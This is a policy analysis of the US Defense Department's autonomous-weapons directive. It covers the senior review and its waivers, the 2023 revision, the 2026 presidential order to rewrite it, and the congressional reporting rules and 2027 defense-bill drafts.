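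### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who approve systems at either stage may request a waiver without the others' agreement. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The Deputy Secretary can waive both rounds of approval and the criteria that go with them. Scharre calls this an escape clause from the entire approval process. The waiver does not cover the human judgment clause, the testing rules or the duty to conduct a legal review, which appear elsewhere in the directive. If a war broke out while the Army was still developing its munition, a waiver would let it field the weapon without the three officials' approval. The Army would still have to test the weapon, but it would lose the judgment of senior people outside the service, who have less reason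 to want the program to succeed.

Human Rights Watch urged the department to limit its use of waivers and to make the reviews transparent. The argument for keeping waivers is that an enemy might field something that US forces could counter only with an autonomous weapon, when a delay of weeks would matter. This argument supports emergency waivers better than waivers with no end date.

### Has any weapon gone through the review?

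There is no public record of a weapon passing or failing the senior review. Reviews may have taken place without being made public, though the evidence that none did is much stronger for the directive's first decade than for the years since.

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." The Congressional Research Service was more cautious in a primer first published that month, which said that no weapon was known to have gone through the review because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch quoted the same finding from the primer's November 2022 edition. Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, went further in 2022 and wrote that no part of the department "has even tried" to take a weapon through the review.

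The spokesperson's denial did not explain why no weapon had needed the review. According to Breaking Defense, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review, or the department had waived it. Allen took the lack of attempts as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was. But it is weak evidence of that, because officers who wrongly believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons would not have applied, and according to Scharre, the 2012 text did not make clear how to start the process.

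In 2023 the department stopped saying whether it had reviewed any weapons. On 30 January an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, and a spokesperson repeated this in September, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. But in August a senior defense expert on autonomy and AI told the same outlet, "We have started that process", and added that the matter was "not unclassified." This is the best public evidence that reviews have begun, but the expert was not named, and the remarks do not show which weapons were involved or whether officials approved any.

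DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department had still not confirmed any review by that December. The Congressional Research Service left its earlier finding out of the March 2026 edition of its primer, which states only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed such weapons. In July 2026, Tan wrote in Just Security that there were no reports of the US military authorizing offensive, fully autonomous weapons for deployment, but that the department had not directly denied it either. He mentioned Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that could eventually produce such weapons.

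### Replicator

The department's silence about its use of the review began as it was trying to field drones much faster. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who had signed the 2023 directive, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years. The Associated Press expected the program to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to use, including in weapons (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the news agency whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

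Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which is correct under the directive's definitions. The number of drones would not by itself overwhelm the review, because officials approve each type of weapon rather than each copy. But the two-year deadline gave Replicator's managers a strong incentive to choose weapons that qualified for an exemption or to request a waiver, which Hicks could grant as Deputy Secretary. There is no public evidence that she granted one for Replicator.

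The push to field autonomous systems has continued under Hegseth. An internal memo reportedly set near-term deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What the department must tell Congress

Congress has responded with reporting rules in three successive annual National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs). *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) requires the Department of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

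U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires an annual report to the same committees through 2029, and is the rule most likely to reveal how the department uses the review. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, granted a waiver, not approved or are still reviewing, with dates for approvals and waivers. When lawmakers released the bill in December 2024, officials were still "tight-lipped" about which weapons they had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024).

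The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all relevant earlier periods, as determined by the Secretary of Defense. The law requires the department to send the report to the committees but not to publish it, so the department may have met the deadline even though no public copy is known. The report must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex, so even a published copy might not name the weapons.

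Section 1061 of the *FY2026 NDAA* requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This supplies some of what the directive leaves out, since an official must now state how long the emergency is expected to last. But the committees learn of a waiver only after the Deputy Secretary has granted it, and the section gives them no power to block it. The section also adds legal reviews to the annual reports. Liang reports that a Senate committee has since proposed writing the review process itself into law.

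None of these laws requires the department to list the weapons it has exempted. If the Army decided that its munition was semi-autonomous, it would have to record the decision in its own files, but the weapon would not have to appear in the annual report.

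## What the 2023 revision changed, and the rewrite ordered in 2026

Much of the review procedure dates from January 2023, when the department replaced the 2012 directive. The new version kept the core of the old one: the human judgment clause, the definition of an autonomous weapon system, and the requirement for approval before formal development and again before fielding. Most of the additions either concern AI, which the 2012 text never mentions, or help a military service work out whether it needs to apply for review and how to do so. A few other edits loosened the rules.

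### What the department added

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No mention | AI in weapons must follow the AI Ethical Principles and the responsible AI strategy | One more criterion at each stage of the review |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other conditions | A weapon needs a boundary as well as a clock |
| A weapon that cannot keep to its limits | Must stop or "seek" operator input | Must stop or "obtain" operator input | An unanswered request is not enough |
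| Risks to non-targets | No separate criterion | Approvers check before development | The service must explain how the weapon will spare bystanders |
| Reprogramming | No requirement | Tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly | Faster correction of unintended behavior |
| Modified weapons | No rule on when an approval stops applying | Substantial differences require a new review | A service cannot stretch one approval to cover a different use |
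| Help for applicants | None | A working group, a flow chart and a named office | A service knows where to apply and can get advice first |

The limit on area matters because a time limit alone does little to confine a fast weapon. A drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour covers 50 kilometers in 20 minutes.

A service that can reprogram a weapon overnight to correct a faulty classifier can also use that ability to load a new set of targets. The rule on modified weapons limits this, because the weapon's approval may no longer cover it if the target set is substantially different.

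The Department of Defense printed the five AI Ethical Principles in full in the 2023 text. They come from a memorandum that the Secretary of Defense issued on 21 February 2020:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology and how its developers built it.
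- Reliable: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves.

The last principle adds the most to the rest of the directive. The directive does not require an autonomous weapon to have a supervisor, but under this principle, one that uses AI must have some way to shut down if it starts behaving in unintended ways. The principle does not require a person to trigger the shutdown, so an automatic cutoff might satisfy it. An autonomous weapon that runs on a simple fixed algorithm may not have to meet the principle, even if it could do just as much damage.

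### What the department loosened or moved

The 2023 revision most clearly loosened the rules by exempting operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered only crewed platforms and staffed installations, so an autonomous gun protecting an uncrewed boat would have needed both rounds of senior approval. Since 2023 it has needed neither, as long as an operator supervises it and it attacks only materiel targets. Nobody aboard an uncrewed boat can die because its gun reacts too slowly, so the usual argument for letting a defensive gun fire by itself does not apply.

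The department also widened the older exemption. In 2012, the exemption covered "onboard defense" of crewed platforms and "static defense" of installations. The 2023 text adds networked defense, so the weapon no longer has to be on the ship or at the base it protects.

The 2023 revision removed a 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to select and engage new targets by themselves if the radio link failed. For example, jamming might cut the link while a drone's operator is deciding which truck to attack. Under the 2012 text, a drone designed to pick a truck itself at that point would have needed the senior review.

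The deletion had a limited effect. A drone designed to choose its own target after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so the 2023 text requires it to go through the senior review unless another exemption applies. The department gave up a specific design rule against a drone choosing its own target by accident. The general rules on testing and failures still cover that case, but less directly.

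The deletion and the new exemption together leave a gap. A weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle is exempt only if its design lets an operator intervene. The operator of a ship's gun is usually aboard, but the operator of a robot boat's gun may be far away and depend on a radio link. The 2023 text does not make clear whether the gun still counts as operator-supervised once the enemy has jammed that link.

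The 2023 revision also removed an exception from the waiver paragraph. In 2012 the Deputy Secretary could waive the review's criteria "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review." A legal review is still compulsory, because a separate paragraph requires the services to conduct one for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. But the 2012 exception preserved a review coordinated with the department's general counsel, while the 2023 text requires that coordination only for weapons that go through senior approval. A weapon with a waiver might therefore be fielded after only its own service's lawyers had reviewed it.

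The edit most likely to alarm a careful reader is in the testing requirements, where the 2012 text called for measures to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated and the 2023 text calls for "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy trying to fool it, but someone must now decide how much confidence is sufficient. The edit probably wasn't meant to lower the standard, because the 2023 section on testing still opens with the aim "to ensure" the same thing.

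A new sentence in the definition of failure probably matters more. The 2012 text required the department to minimize failures but set no limit, which could be read to favor never firing, since that is the surest way to avoid them. The 2023 standard of acceptable risk rules out that reading, and a program manager can cite it to a tester who wants the risk lower still.

The 2023 revision changed "human operator" to "operator", but this had no practical effect. Both versions define an operator as a person, and the word "human" is still in the human judgment clause.

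### How commentators judged the revision

Horowitz, whose office led the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and that it aimed to create a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon. Inside Defense quoted him as calling the edits "minor clarifications and refinements." That is a fair description of most of the edits, but not of the new criteria for AI or the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which removed a class of lethal weapons from the senior review.

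Scharre considers the definition of a specific target group the most significant clarification. The wording supports this view, because nothing in the 2012 text stopped a service from treating every tank of one model as a single group. But officials may have always read the term narrowly, in which case the definition only recorded existing practice.

Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense after the release thought the new text would help developers. It made the process easier to start but the review itself more demanding. The number of criteria rose from five to seven before development and from six to seven before fielding, and two of the older criteria gained conditions on monitoring and reprogramming. The developers who benefited most were those whose weapons no longer needed review under the wider exemptions.

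Human Rights Watch saw the revision as a missed chance to prohibit some weapons outright. It agrees with Horowitz, who told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." The 2012 text did not do so either. Its exemption from senior review for defensive weapons excluded "selecting humans as targets", so weapons aimed at people had to be reviewed but were not banned. The 2023 text has the same effect because it limits the exemption to materiel targets. The revision therefore barely changed the disagreement between the Department and those who think that weapons of this kind should never exist.

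### The order of June 2026

The President ordered the next revision on 5 June 2026, in one sentence of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a long document on AI in national security. The order gave the Secretary 90 days to issue an update and called for annual reviews to keep up with AI. Its stated aim is the deliberate adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and remain consistent with the memorandum's general policy.

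The 90-day deadline, counted from 5 June, fell on 3 September, but no public text was known by early December. The department may have issued a text without releasing it, although it cleared both earlier versions for public release. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so there may be new rules on military AI that the public cannot read.

The White House did not specify which parts of the directive should change, and the memorandum does not mention the senior review or the human judgment clause. Its general policy gives reasons both to loosen the directive and to keep its safeguards. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and says earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy, which makes a senior review with seven criteria at each stage an obvious candidate for cutting. But it also calls for rigorous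 testing and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it criticizes rival countries for using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

Hegseth's own preference is easier to guess. In the AI strategy he signed in January, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes this line as a sign of what the department is likely to decide.

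The AI Ethical Principles still apply to weapons, at least on the public record. The 2023 text, the latest version available, makes them binding. The memorandum does not mention them. It rescinds the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM 25) and its associated guidance, but the principles predate NSM 25 and do not depend on it. Their future is less certain, because the memorandum also requires the department to align all its relevant policies with the new one. The memorandum's list of qualities overlaps with "reliable" and "governable" but has no close counterpart to "traceable", the principle that requires people to understand how a weapon's AI works.

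Meanwhile, the department is building an organization to field these weapons in large numbers. Vincent reports that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". The 2023 text covers every part of the department, so it would apply to the command. But it assigns responsibility for designing weapons and submitting them for review to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. If the new command acquired its own weapons, the directive would need to be updated to add it to that list, whatever one thinks of the review.

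Congress has started another process that could influence the annual reviews. The 2026 defense act provides for a steering committee on advanced AI under the Deputy Secretary, who grants waivers, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in the senior review. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, including on safeguards to maintain appropriate human decision-making. As of the end of June, no public material showed that the committee had been set up.

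### Senator Gallego's objections

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth to object. Gallego (2026) argued that an update that weakened safeguards and disrupted rigorous reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze those risks. The department took about a year and a half to produce the original directive, from the spring of 2011 to November 2012, though amending a directive should take less time than writing a new one.

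The more original part of Gallego's letter is about allies. US forces depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly over their territory. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians in a host country, the host government might withdraw that permission. An enemy who understood this would have a motive to cause such an accident by feeding false signals to a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this threat and whether it briefed allies when it brought autonomous weapons onto their territory.

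This is a good argument for testing against deliberate deception, which the 2023 text already requires. It is a weaker objection to the rewrite, because nobody outside the department had seen a draft and the memorandum does not order any cut in testing. Gallego also asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from AI decision-support tools. The 2023 text may not cover these tools at all, so a rewrite could add protection. He wanted answers by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

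### The 2027 defense act

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 that would write the directive's human judgment clause and senior review into law, so that the department could not rewrite them itself. Liang reports that in the draft the committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

It also tries to make the clause more specific. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include ways to intervene or stop an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which would help investigators find out why a weapon hit the wrong thing. The department would keep a repository of failures and near misses, and AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

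A strict duty to allow supervision would go well beyond the directive, which permits autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after launch. But its effect would depend largely on how it is qualified. The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. The version of that bill published by GovInfo requires supervision and means of intervention only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. A duty qualified in this way would still allow engineers to build a munition that operates without a communications link.

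The committee modeled its draft mainly on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) assigns weapons to two levels of human judgment, according to how much danger they pose to people if they fail. This would begin to replace one vague standard with several, although two levels is a coarse scale. Liang's description of the committee's draft does not mention the levels.

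The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as anticipated against a realistic enemy. The office may be unable to do this, because the department's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The House has deferred more to the Pentagon. On 5 June, its Armed Services Committee approved a version that tells the Pentagon to update the directive itself, considering many of the same issues, but specifies less about the result. The full House had passed its defense bill by late July, according to *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure* (Ioanes, 2026).

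The Senate bill has moved more slowly. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to end debate on taking up the bill failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Senators moved again to take up the bill on 27 July. Congress had not enacted the authorization act by early December.

The two chambers must agree on one text before it can become law. Under the Senate committee's version, the department could reissue the directive but could not drop the human judgment clause or the senior review. The House committee's version would let the department decide whether to keep them.
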